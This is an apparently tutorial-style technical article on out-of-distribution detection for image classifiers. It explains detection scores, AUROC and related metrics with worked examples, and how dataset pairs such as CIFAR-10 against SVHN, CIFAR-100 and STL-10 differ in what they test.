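# Out-of-distribution detection scored by AUROC across dataset pairs, and why good detection does not imply good calibration

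## What does an out-of-distribution detector do?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. It matters for classifiers because they can only choose from a fixed list of answers. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a network trained on it can only answer with one of those ten classes. If the input is a house number from SVHN (Street View House Numbers, a dataset of digits cropped from street photographs), the network still returns one of the ten, often with a high probability. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows a CIFAR-10 classifier that gave its chosen class a probability of 0.99 on an SVHN image, compared with 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image.

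An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In benchmarks, the different source is usually a second dataset. An ID test set and an OOD test set form a dataset pair, written with the ID dataset first, as in "CIFAR-10 against SVHN".

A detector gives each input a detection score, a single number used to rank inputs from familiar to foreign. Inputs on the familiar side of a threshold go to the classifier, and the rest go to a human or a fallback rule. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold so that the detector accepts a high fraction of familiar inputs, usually 95%. They use only in-distribution data to set it because nobody can collect in advance every kind of foreign input that a system will meet.

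### Logits, softmax and temperature

The last layer of a classifier with K classes puts out K real numbers, z_1 to z_K, called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T is a positive number, 1 by default. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities and a lower one sharpens them, but the order of the classes doesn't change, so the predicted class stays the same. The classifier's confidence is the probability of that class. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, confidence is 0.94 at T = 1 and 0.74 at T = 2.

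Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". Softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 give the top class the same probability, 0.94, as logits of 4, 1 and 0. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketch what can happen far from the training data in a two-class problem. The learnt function continues in the same direction, the logit moves further and further from the point where the two classes are equally likely, and softmax turns that extrapolation into a probability of 1.

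### The detection scores

Five scores recur in the experiments. In the table, a higher value of each score means a more foreign input, though many papers use the opposite sign. The symbol h denotes an input's features, the vector that a late layer of the network computes before the logits.

| Score | Formula | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max_k p_k | one minus a probability |
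| Predictive entropy | −Σ_k p_k log p_k | from 0 to log K |
| Energy | −T · log Σ_k exp(z_k / T) | any real number |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | 0 upwards |
| Feature density | −log Σ_c w_c N(h; μ_c, S_c) | any real number |

Maximum softmax probability reuses the classifier's confidence, treating an input as more foreign the lower the confidence is. It is the only one of the five based directly on a probability, but that probability is easy to misread. A confidence of 0.9 is the probability that the predicted class is correct, assuming the correct class is on the list, so the remaining 10% is not the probability that the input is foreign.

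Predictive entropy uses all K probabilities instead of only the largest. For ten classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when all ten are equal. Its weakness is that a familiar but ambiguous image also scores high. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* by adding digits with several plausible labels to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and using photographs of clothing as the foreign set. The entropies of the clothing images took arbitrary values and overlapped with those of the digits.

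Energy retains the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. At T = 1, the energy is −4.07 for logits of 4, 1 and 0, and −14.07 for logits of 14, 11 and 10, though confidence is the same for both. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. On familiar images the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so adding them cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In their SVHN example, the energies were clearly separated, at −11.19 for the familiar image and −7.11 for the house number, although the confidences were almost equal.

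They also argue that training pushes energy down on the training data, which would make energy a stand-in for how common an input is. Training only tends to do this, because the usual classification loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not those probabilities. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes receive larger logits regardless of the image, and that raw energy mixes this class bias with the signal. Its remedy still starts from energy but first subtracts each class's average logit. Liu and colleagues call energy "non-probabilistic". An energy of −7.11 does not correspond to any particular probability and is meaningful only in comparison with other energies from the same network.

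The Mahalanobis score uses a network's features instead of its outputs. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) run the training images through the trained network, then compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix S shared by all classes. They score a new input by its distance to the nearest class mean. S scales this distance so that a deviation of a given size adds much less in directions where features vary a lot than in directions where they hardly vary.

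Feature density fits a full Gaussian distribution to each class, with its own covariance S_c, weights each Gaussian by the class's share w_c of the training data, and adds them up. The result is a probability density, not a probability, so it can exceed one and it changes with the units of the features. You can get a probability from it only by integrating over a region.

Confidence and the two feature scores therefore measure different distances. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), Liu, Lin and colleagues point out that an ordinary output layer's confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundaries between classes. An image deep on the "ship" side of a boundary gets high confidence even if it is far from every ship in the training set. The extended version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep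 Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), treats distance to the boundary and distance to the training data as equally important parts of uncertainty.

### Four methods that later experiments compare

Several methods change the network or its predictions before a score is computed. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, distinguish the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that condenses them into a number.

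Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each step. In Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani keep dropout on at test time, pass the same image through the network many times and average the resulting probabilities. The score is either the entropy of that average or how much the probabilities vary between passes.

Deep ensembles reach a similar average by training several networks separately. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train five networks by default, each on the whole training set and from its own random starting weights. The networks tend to agree near the training data and extrapolate differently away from it, so their averaged probabilities are flatter, and have higher entropy, on unfamiliar inputs.

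SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), from Liu and colleagues, needs only one network. It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training data, and limits how far each layer can stretch its input. It then averages softmax outputs over the spread of logit values given by this variance. Its detection score, the Dempster–Shafer metric, falls as the logits grow.

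DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps the ordinary softmax layer and the same limit on stretching. After training, Mukhoti and colleagues fit the class-wise Gaussians described above to the features. Feature density is the detection score, and softmax entropy separately measures how ambiguous a familiar image is.

The limit on stretching, spectral normalization, is there to prevent what the field calls feature collapse. A network that learns only to tell ten classes apart has no reason to preserve anything else about an image, and it may map a foreign image onto the same features as a familiar one. No distance or density can separate the two after that. Together with residual connections, which add each layer's input back to its output, spectral normalization ties distances between features to distances between inputs:

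L_1 · d(x, x′) ≤ d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L_2 · d(x, x′)

The lower bound, with L_1 above zero, keeps the features of different inputs apart. The upper bound prevents a trivial change in the image from moving its features far.

For ensembles and dropout, the choice of measure matters because predictions can be flat for two reasons. Suppose two networks each give probabilities of one half to "cat" and "dog". Their average has an entropy of 0.69, and they agree completely. Now suppose one network gives all its probability to "cat" and the other all of it to "dog". The average is again half and half, with the same entropy, but all of it comes from disagreement. The identity behind this reads:

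entropy of the average = average of the entropies + mutual information

Mutual information is the part due to disagreement, 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. It reflects uncertainty from a lack of training data (epistemic uncertainty), while the average of the entropies reflects ambiguity in the image (aleatoric uncertainty).

Published comparisons do not always use the same score for a given method. Mukhoti and colleagues score SNGP by the entropy of its averaged softmax outputs rather than the Dempster–Shafer metric of the original paper. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) considered fourteen ways of condensing a distribution into one number and used whichever worked best for each method, because the measure its inventors proposed often limited its performance. A row labelled "SNGP" or "ensemble" in a results table therefore describes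 one method with one score. The scores also differ in scale. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) observe that most single-pass methods, with SNGP as the exception, do not express uncertainty as a probability.

### Where the dataset-pair test came from

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) started the practice of testing detectors on pairs of datasets. A later survey, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and notes that earlier work on anomalies for deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. Using existing public datasets and treating one of them as out-of-distribution made the test easy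 to run and repeat.

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" uses maximum softmax probability, which requires no retraining or tuning, to tell a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones and OOD inputs from ID inputs. It reports AUROC rather than accuracy, because accuracy depends on the threshold and can be high for a detector that always guesses the more common group. For OOD detection, AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly drawn ID input and a randomly drawn OOD input in the right order, so random guessing gives 50%. The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common each group is.

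For images they trained classifiers on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The foreign images were scenes from the SUN dataset, handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot), typeface letters (notMNIST), CIFAR-10 pictures in black and white, and random noise of two kinds. Neither SVHN nor STL-10, both common choices today, was among them. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained these figures:

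| Dataset pair | AUROC (%) | Mean confidence on the OOD images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SUN | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 against Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 against SUN | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 against Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST against Omniglot | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST against notMNIST | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST against black-and-white CIFAR-10 | 95 | 87 |
| MNIST against Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
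| MNIST against uniform noise | 99 | 83 |

Among the MNIST pairs, detection gets worse as confidence on the foreign images rises. This relationship doesn't hold across classifiers. Both CIFAR networks had a mean confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise, but the AUROC was 97 for the CIFAR-10 network and 88 for the CIFAR-100 network. AUROC compares confidence on foreign images with confidence on familiar ones, and the CIFAR-100 network was presumably less confident on familiar images, since it misclassified a fifth of its own test images.

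The baseline also worked on text and speech, though less well in some cases. Its AUROC was 98 or more on speech recordings with added background noise, but only 75 on newsgroup subjects left out of training. It was 61 for a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, which resemble newspaper prose. On the first task, finding wrong predictions, AUROC was 97 for MNIST, 93 for CIFAR-10 and 87 for CIFAR-100. To improve on the baseline, Hendrycks and Gimpel added a module that learns to reconstruct the input and to recognise distorted training images. It raised AUROC for MNIST against notMNIST from 87, the baseline's figure in a new run, to 100.

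Later papers, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which presented the ODIN detector, kept the protocol and tried to beat the baseline. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.88 for the softmax score and 93.92 for the Mahalanobis distance on its own. They reached their best figure, 99.14, by adding two steps that are not in the formula in the table of scores. They nudged each input slightly towards its nearest class, and they combined scores from several layers using weights fitted on validation samples.

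In the first paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, which labeled it as digits with a mean confidence of 91%. The AUROC for that pair was still 90, because real digits mostly received higher confidences. They concluded that softmax probabilities "are not directly useful as confidence estimates". A detector can still use them because it needs only their order. Someone who acts on a stated 91% needs calibration, which means that confidence matches the frequency of correct predictions. AUROC doesn't measure this, so a model can separate two datasets well and still be poorly calibrated.

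## How is AUROC computed for a dataset pair, and what does it leave out?

AUROC summarises how well a detector ranks the images in an OOD test set above those in an ID test set. To compute it, you run the trained network on both sets and keep one detection score per image. The detector flags every image that scores above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD images flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID images flagged. Both rates rise as the threshold is lowered. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve.

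### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 on four ID images and 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40 on three OOD images. The detection score is one minus confidence, so the detector flags the least confident images first. Lowering the threshold past one image at a time gives these points:

| Newly flagged image (confidence) | Source | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 0 |
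| 0.40 | OOD | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.55 | OOD | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | ID | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.80 | ID | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.85 | OOD | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.90 | ID | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.95 | ID | 1 | 1 |

The curve rises by a third at each OOD image and moves right by a quarter at each ID image. Its height is 2/3 over the left half of the plot and 1 over the right half, so the area is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.833. Papers usually report this as 83.3.

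Counting pairs gives the same number. Four ID images and three OOD images form twelve pairs. One OOD image has a confidence of 0.85, which is higher than the ID images at 0.80 and 0.60, so those two pairs are in the wrong order. The other ten are in the right order, which gives 10/12 = 0.833. The two calculations agree because each ID image adds a vertical strip to the area under the curve. The strip is a quarter wide, and its height is the share of OOD images with lower confidence than that ID image. Adding the strips therefore gives the share of all pairs that are in the right order.

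Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, state the general formula for a score s, a random ID input x and a random OOD input x′:

AUROC = P(s(x′) > s(x)) + ½ · P(s(x′) = s(x))

Each tie counts as one half. If the OOD image at 0.85 had a confidence of 0.80 instead, it would tie with one of the ID images, the count would be 10.5 and AUROC would be 0.875. A detector that gives every image the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. Rounding can also cause ties. When the largest of ten logits exceeds each of the others by 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1, so all such images tie.

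The link between the area and the pairs is older than deep learning. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it to radiologists. In their setting, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. They pointed out that the Wilcoxon statistic, a standard test for comparing two groups, estimates the same quantity. The Mann–Whitney form of that statistic, U, is the number of correctly ordered pairs, so for m ID images and n OOD images:

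AUROC = U / (m · n)

You can compute U by sorting the images instead of comparing every pair. You sort all the images from most familiar to most foreign, add up the ranks of the OOD images and subtract n(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of OOD images. In the example, the three OOD images have ranks 3, 6 and 7, which add up to 16, so U = 16 − 6 = 10. For two test sets of 10,000 images each, this means sorting 20,000 numbers instead of comparing 100 million pairs.

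### What cannot change AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so no strictly increasing transformation can change it. You could square all seven confidences in the example, take their logarithms or rescale them to the range from 0.50 to 0.51, and AUROC would still be 0.833. This lets us compare an energy, a distance and a probability on the same dataset pair, but it also means AUROC can't measure calibration.

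With three or more classes, changing the softmax temperature can change which of two images has the higher confidence. At T = 1, logits of 3, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.91, and logits of 2, 0 and −10 give 0.88. At T = 4, the confidences are 0.51 and 0.60, so the order has reversed. A different temperature can therefore change the AUROC of maximum softmax probability, usually by reordering images whose confidences were close.

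The relative size of the two test sets doesn't affect AUROC either. If you copied every ID image in the example ten times, the number of correctly ordered pairs would go from 10 of 12 to 100 of 120, which is the same fraction. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, attributes this to AUROC using only the relative ranking of the two groups. Small sets make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

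This holds only if the kinds of images within each set stay the same. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) deals with detectors that score boxes around objects, and splits AUROC into a weighted average over subgroups:

AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h π_g · ρ_h · A_gh

Here π_g is the share of ID boxes in subgroup g, ρ_h is the share of OOD boxes in subgroup h, and A_gh is the AUROC between those two subgroups. In the paper's example, the distances of small boxes average 10 for ID and 12 for OOD, and those of large boxes average 0 for ID and 2 for OOD, all with a standard deviation of 1. Among boxes of the same size, AUROC is 0.92. With equal shares of small and large boxes in both sets, the overall AUROC is only 0.71, because small ID boxes nearly always have larger distances than large OOD boxes. If all the OOD boxes were small, the overall AUROC would be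 0.96, and if they were all large, 0.46. A single threshold that accepts 95% of the ID boxes flags about three quarters of the small OOD boxes and practically none of the large ones. The same can happen with photographs, for instance if a detector's score depends partly on brightness and one test set contains more dark images.

The calculation doesn't use class labels. A classifier could call every cat a dog, and its AUROC would be the same as long as the scores stayed in the same order. If the classifier gets the ID image at 0.60 in the example wrong, sending that image to a human would be useful, but AUROC counts it as a false alarm. Paplhám and colleagues derive the best possible score for a dataset pair, the likelihood ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x), which is how common an input is in the OOD source divided by how common it is in the ID source. This ratio contains no class labels or predictions.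 It also changes with the OOD source, so the best score for SVHN may not be the best for another OOD dataset.

### FPR95 and AUPR

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including some that would flag half of the ID images, but a working system uses one threshold at a time. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In the example, accepting at least 95% of the four ID images means accepting all four, which puts the threshold at a confidence of 0.60. That threshold also accepts one of the three OOD images, the one at 0.85, so FPR95 is 33%.

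Sources define FPR95 differently. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which applies detectors to arc welding, uses the definition above. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, uses the opposite one, in which the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on detection in graph data, and the pytorch-ood library's evaluation code, *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, also use this second definition. Under it, the example has an FPR95 of 50%, because catching all three OOD images also flags the ID images at 0.60 and 0.80. AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when you swap the roles of ID and OOD, provided you also reverse the sign of the score.

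Detectors with nearly the same AUROC can differ widely in FPR95. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained three variants of a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and tested seven detection scores on each. For one variant, with SVHN as the OOD set, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 89.69, and a score that measures how isolated an image is among its neighbours in feature space had 89.96. Their FPR95 values were 61% and 47%, calculated from the complements reported in the paper's supplement. In three of the six combinations of variant and OOD set, the score with the best AUROC did not have the best FPR95.

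AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, keeps the true-positive rate, also called recall, but replaces the false-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. A common way to compute the area is to go down the list from most to least foreign, note the precision at each OOD image and average those values. In the example the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/5, so AUPR is 0.87.

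AUPR depends on the ratio of ID to OOD images. With ten copies of every ID image, 20 ID images instead of two come before the last OOD image. The precision at that point falls from 3/5 to 3/23, and AUPR falls from 0.87 to 0.71, while AUROC stays the same. AUPR also depends on which group counts as positive. Ranking the original seven images by familiarity and treating ID as positive gives an AUPR of 0.89. The pytorch-ood code therefore computes both versions, and a table that reports AUPR without naming the positive group is hard to interpret.

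*What Information Matters?* recommends AUPR when OOD inputs are rare, because AUROC can then overstate how well a detector performs. AUPR helps only if the proportion of OOD inputs in the test is similar to the proportion in use. Szyc and colleagues used equal numbers of ID and OOD images, as many benchmarks do, and at that ratio AUPR and AUROC ranked almost the same methods first. If a system rarely receives OOD inputs in use, AUPR from a balanced test can overstate its performance as much as AUROC does.

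### When foreign inputs are rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of ID inputs, and one input in 1,000 is OOD. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are OOD, and the detector catches 900 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 ID inputs. Of its 50,850 alarms, 900, or about 1.8%, are real. On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

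If the scores of both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, this detector's AUROC would be 0.98, which is good by the usual standard. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but under the same assumption, the catch rate would fall from 90% to about 31% before half of the alarms were real.

Whether 1.8% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only sends the image to a slower model, that model handles about 5% of the traffic and most of the out-of-distribution inputs are caught. If every alarm interrupts a person, that person checks about 56 images for each one that is out-of-distribution, and may stop paying attention. AUROC isn't enough to decide whether this precision is acceptable, because it doesn't account for the base rate or the consequences of an error.

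### Equal AUROC, different score distributions

AUROC also leaves out how far apart the scores are. A detector that gives every ID image a confidence of 0.99 and every OOD image 0.98 has an AUROC of 1, and so does one that gives them 0.99 and 0.30. Zhang and Du (2026) point out in *Bounded AUKS* that, in industrial inspection, a perfect AUROC can come with a wide range of workable thresholds or with almost none.

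A narrow gap matters if scores drift after someone has set the threshold. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection From Semantic Similarity Scores* (2020) reports that the scores of familiar data shift significantly between training runs, and recommends a majority vote over five runs. In the first detector above, the threshold must lie between 0.98 and 0.99, so if every confidence dropped by 0.01, the detector would flag all the familiar images.

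Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2023) raised the same objection with two models that had nearly equal AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but different score distributions. They proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which plots both error rates against the threshold itself. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and FNR (the false-negative rate) as the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses:

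AUTC = ½ ∫₀¹ [FPR(t) + FNR(t)] dt

Lower is better. AUTC is 0 only if every ID score is 0 and every OOD score is 1, and it is 0.5 for a detector that scores both groups alike. The formula has a simpler form. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the curve that shows the share of scores above each threshold equals the average score. Therefore:

AUTC = ½ − ½ · (average OOD score − average ID score)

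AUTC therefore falls as the difference between the two averages grows, so it reflects the gap that AUROC does not measure. With one minus confidence as the score and no further scaling, AUTC is 0.495 for the first detector above and 0.155 for the second.

A drawback of AUTC is that it depends on how the scores are scaled. In the seven-image example, the average score is 0.1875 for the ID images and 0.40 for the OOD images, so AUTC is 0.394. Before computing AUTC, the pytorch-ood code stretches the pooled test scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This changes AUTC to 0.307 for the same images and classifier.

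Transformations that keep the order can move AUTC much further. If you stretch the interval between the detection scores 0.40 and 0.45 until it fills almost the whole scale, AUTC approaches 0.167. If you stretch the interval between 0.15 and 0.20 instead, it approaches 0.417. AUROC is 0.833 in both cases. Comparing energy with maximum softmax probability by AUTC therefore partly means comparing their scales.

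AUTC is also sensitive to outliers when a score has no upper limit, as with energy or Mahalanobis distance, because it rescales scores by the lowest and highest in the test set. For example, if 10,000 ID images average 1 and 10,000 OOD images average 3, with scores ranging from 0 to 4, AUTC is 0.25. If one OOD image then scores 100, the scale becomes 25 times as long, the other scores all fall in the bottom 4% of it, and AUTC rises to 0.49, close to the value for a useless detector. AUROC would hardly change, because that image is only one of 20,000.

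Zhang and Du tested such a measure, AUKS, on ten models that locate defects in photographs of manufactured goods. AUKS is the area between the TPR and FPR curves over the full range of thresholds, so AUTC equals (1 − AUKS)/2. The model ranked first by AUKS on both of their datasets came sixth and ninth by AUROC, and Zhang and Du judged that the AUKS ranking didn't match the quality of the defect maps. They attribute the mismatch to thresholds that nobody would use, where the detector flags nearly everything or nearly nothing.

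Their own measure, Bounded AUKS, averages TPR minus FPR over a limited range of thresholds. The range starts a little above the typical score of normal data and ends at the threshold that about 1% of normal data still exceeds. On photographs of cashew nuts, three models had AUROCs of 95.36, 95.25 and 95.14, and Bounded AUKS values of 0.77, 0.70 and 0.79. The third model, which had the lowest AUROC and the highest Bounded AUKS, produced the cleanest defect maps. Only normal scores determine the range, so a single extreme foreign score can't stretch it. However, an order-preserving transformation that stretches part of the range would still change the result, and someone has to choose the endpoints. Any measure that accounts for the size of the gap between normal and foreign scores depends somewhat on their scale.

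### How much a training seed changes

A reported AUROC usually describes one trained network, and another run of the same training code can produce a rather different one. Szyc and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Accuracy hardly moved, at 92.73% with a standard deviation of 0.27. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN moved a lot for some scores:

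| Detection score | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | Highest minus lowest | Range of ranks among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.77 | 1.09 | 3.28 | 1–3 |
| Maximum logit | 84.35 | 1.51 | 4.76 | 1–5 |
| Energy | 84.27 | 1.52 | 4.77 | 2–6 |
| Local outlier factor (Euclidean) | 82.96 | 7.03 | 27.81 | 1–4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.30 | 6.29 | 23.01 | 4–7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.84 | 14.89 | 50.02 | 1–7 |
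| Local outlier factor (cosine) | 70.80 | 6.30 | 22.39 | 6–7 |

The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images. The local outlier factor is the isolation score mentioned above, computed with two different distance measures. The nearest-neighbour score was either the best or the worst of the seven scores, depending on the seed.

The three scores that use only the network's outputs were much steadier than the four that use features. Szyc and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of describing a class in a space of about 2,000 dimensions from 5,000 training images. Retraining leaves the boundaries between classes roughly where they were but rearranges the features around them. This is plausible, though they didn't test it by varying the number of dimensions alone. It also doesn't explain their text experiment, in which they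 trained a news classifier with eight seeds. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability varied by 35.68 points across those seeds, more than that of any feature-based score, while accuracy stayed near 97.5%.

The dataset pair matters too. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, energy ranked first, maximum logit second and maximum softmax probability third for all of the same ten networks. The AUROC of these scores varied by less than 1.4 points, while that of the nearest-neighbour score still varied by 24 points.

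Fifty points is probably near the largest difference that changing the seed can cause. The nearest-neighbour average of 76.84 is low for this method. Szyc and colleagues cite a benchmark in which it has the highest score, 92.8, for CIFAR-10 against a group of dissimilar datasets, so their network may be a poor fit for the method. When they varied the split between training and test images instead of the seed, its average was 86.66 and its spread was 11.68.

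Other routine choices had effects of a similar size. The three ResNet variants had accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%, but the AUROC of maximum logit against SVHN ranged from 70.13 to 88.99. On a network trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of images, the energy score had an AUROC of 29.08, so it ranked most pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images in the wrong order. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 88.62 on the same network.

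The choice of test images matters far less. Szyc and colleagues drew a random sample of 10,000 OOD images a hundred times, and no AUROC varied by more than 1.5 points. A confidence interval that accounts only for the sampling of test images therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about a training method.

Published differences between detectors are often smaller than the variation between random seeds. In the benchmark that Szyc and colleagues cite, the best detector for CIFAR-10 leads the runner-up by 2.5 points on foreign datasets similar to CIFAR-10 and by 0.1 on dissimilar ones. Even the least variable score in the table has a standard deviation of 1.09. Testing two detectors on the same network removes some of this noise, because a good or bad training run can affect both, but the ranks in the table still changed. Szyc and colleagues recommend training several networks and reporting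 an interval for AUROC instead of a single number, though they acknowledge that this takes a lot of compute for large models.

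## What do CIFAR-10 against SVHN, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 each test?

AUROC shows how well a detector separates two datasets, so the meaning of a high value depends on how those datasets differ. SVHN, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 each differ from CIFAR-10 in another way:

| Dataset | Source | Size in pixels | Classes | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 32 × 32 | 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 10,000 |
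| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 32 × 32 | 100, none of them in CIFAR-10 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | street photographs | 32 × 32 | the digits 0 to 9 | 26,032 |
| STL-10 | ImageNet | 96 × 96 | 10, nine of them in CIFAR-10 | 8,000 |

Tiny Images is a large collection of small pictures from the web, and ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. A CIFAR-10 network takes 32 × 32 pixel images, so experimenters shrink STL-10 images before testing.

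Semantic shift means the images show new classes, as when a classifier of animals and vehicles is given a house number. Covariate shift means known classes look different, as when a classifier trained on photographs is given a pencil sketch of an aeroplane.

### SVHN and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 against SVHN tests detection when both the classes and the appearance of the images change. SVHN's digits are not among CIFAR-10's classes, and its close-ups of house numbers also differ from CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles in colour, contrast and texture. A detector can reach a high AUROC by responding to either difference, and the score doesn't show which one it used.

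The Gram score, which looks for unusual correlations between features in a network's intermediate layers, can do well against SVHN and badly against CIFAR-10. *RankOOD* (2026), which presents a new training method, reports results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. At the threshold that catches 95% of SVHN images, the Gram score wrongly flags 20% of the CIFAR-100 test images, and maximum softmax probability flags 59%. At the threshold that catches 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the Gram score wrongly flags 93%, hardly better than guessing, and maximum softmax probability still flags 59%. Someone who tested only on SVHN would choose the Gram score and get a detector that is poor at spotting new objects in familiar-looking pictures.

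CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 mostly tests semantic shift, because both datasets come from Tiny Images and their images look similar. Some of the new classes are close to known ones. For example, CIFAR-100 has wolves and pickup trucks, while CIFAR-10 has dogs and trucks. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) argues that such close cases are probably harder and can be more dangerous, as when a diagnosis system confidently classifies a new disease as a known one.

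The order of the two datasets also matters. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) measured an AUROC of 86.7 for maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but only 78.1 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, although both tests use the same images. As in Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, the likely reason is that the CIFAR-100 classifier is less confident on its own test images. It classifies only 79% of them correctly, compared with 96% for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

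### STL-10 and its nine shared classes

STL-10 and CIFAR-10 share nine classes (aeroplanes, birds, cars, cats, deer, dogs, horses, ships and trucks) and differ only in the tenth, which is monkeys in STL-10 and frogs in CIFAR-10. Each STL-10 class has 800 test images, so 7,200 of the 8,000 belong to CIFAR-10 classes. A detector can raise its AUROC on this pair by rejecting cats and ships that the classifier may name correctly. Tajwar and colleagues left the pair out of their comparison because of the overlap.

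Whether this makes STL-10 a bad test depends on what the detector is for. A detector meant to find new classes should flag images whose correct label is not on the classifier's list, while one meant to find dataset changes should flag any image from a different source than the training data, even if it shows the same kinds of objects.

These two aims lead to very different scores on CIFAR-10 against STL-10. Suppose a new-class detector ranks every monkey above every CIFAR-10 image and can't tell the other STL-10 images from CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC is then

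0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

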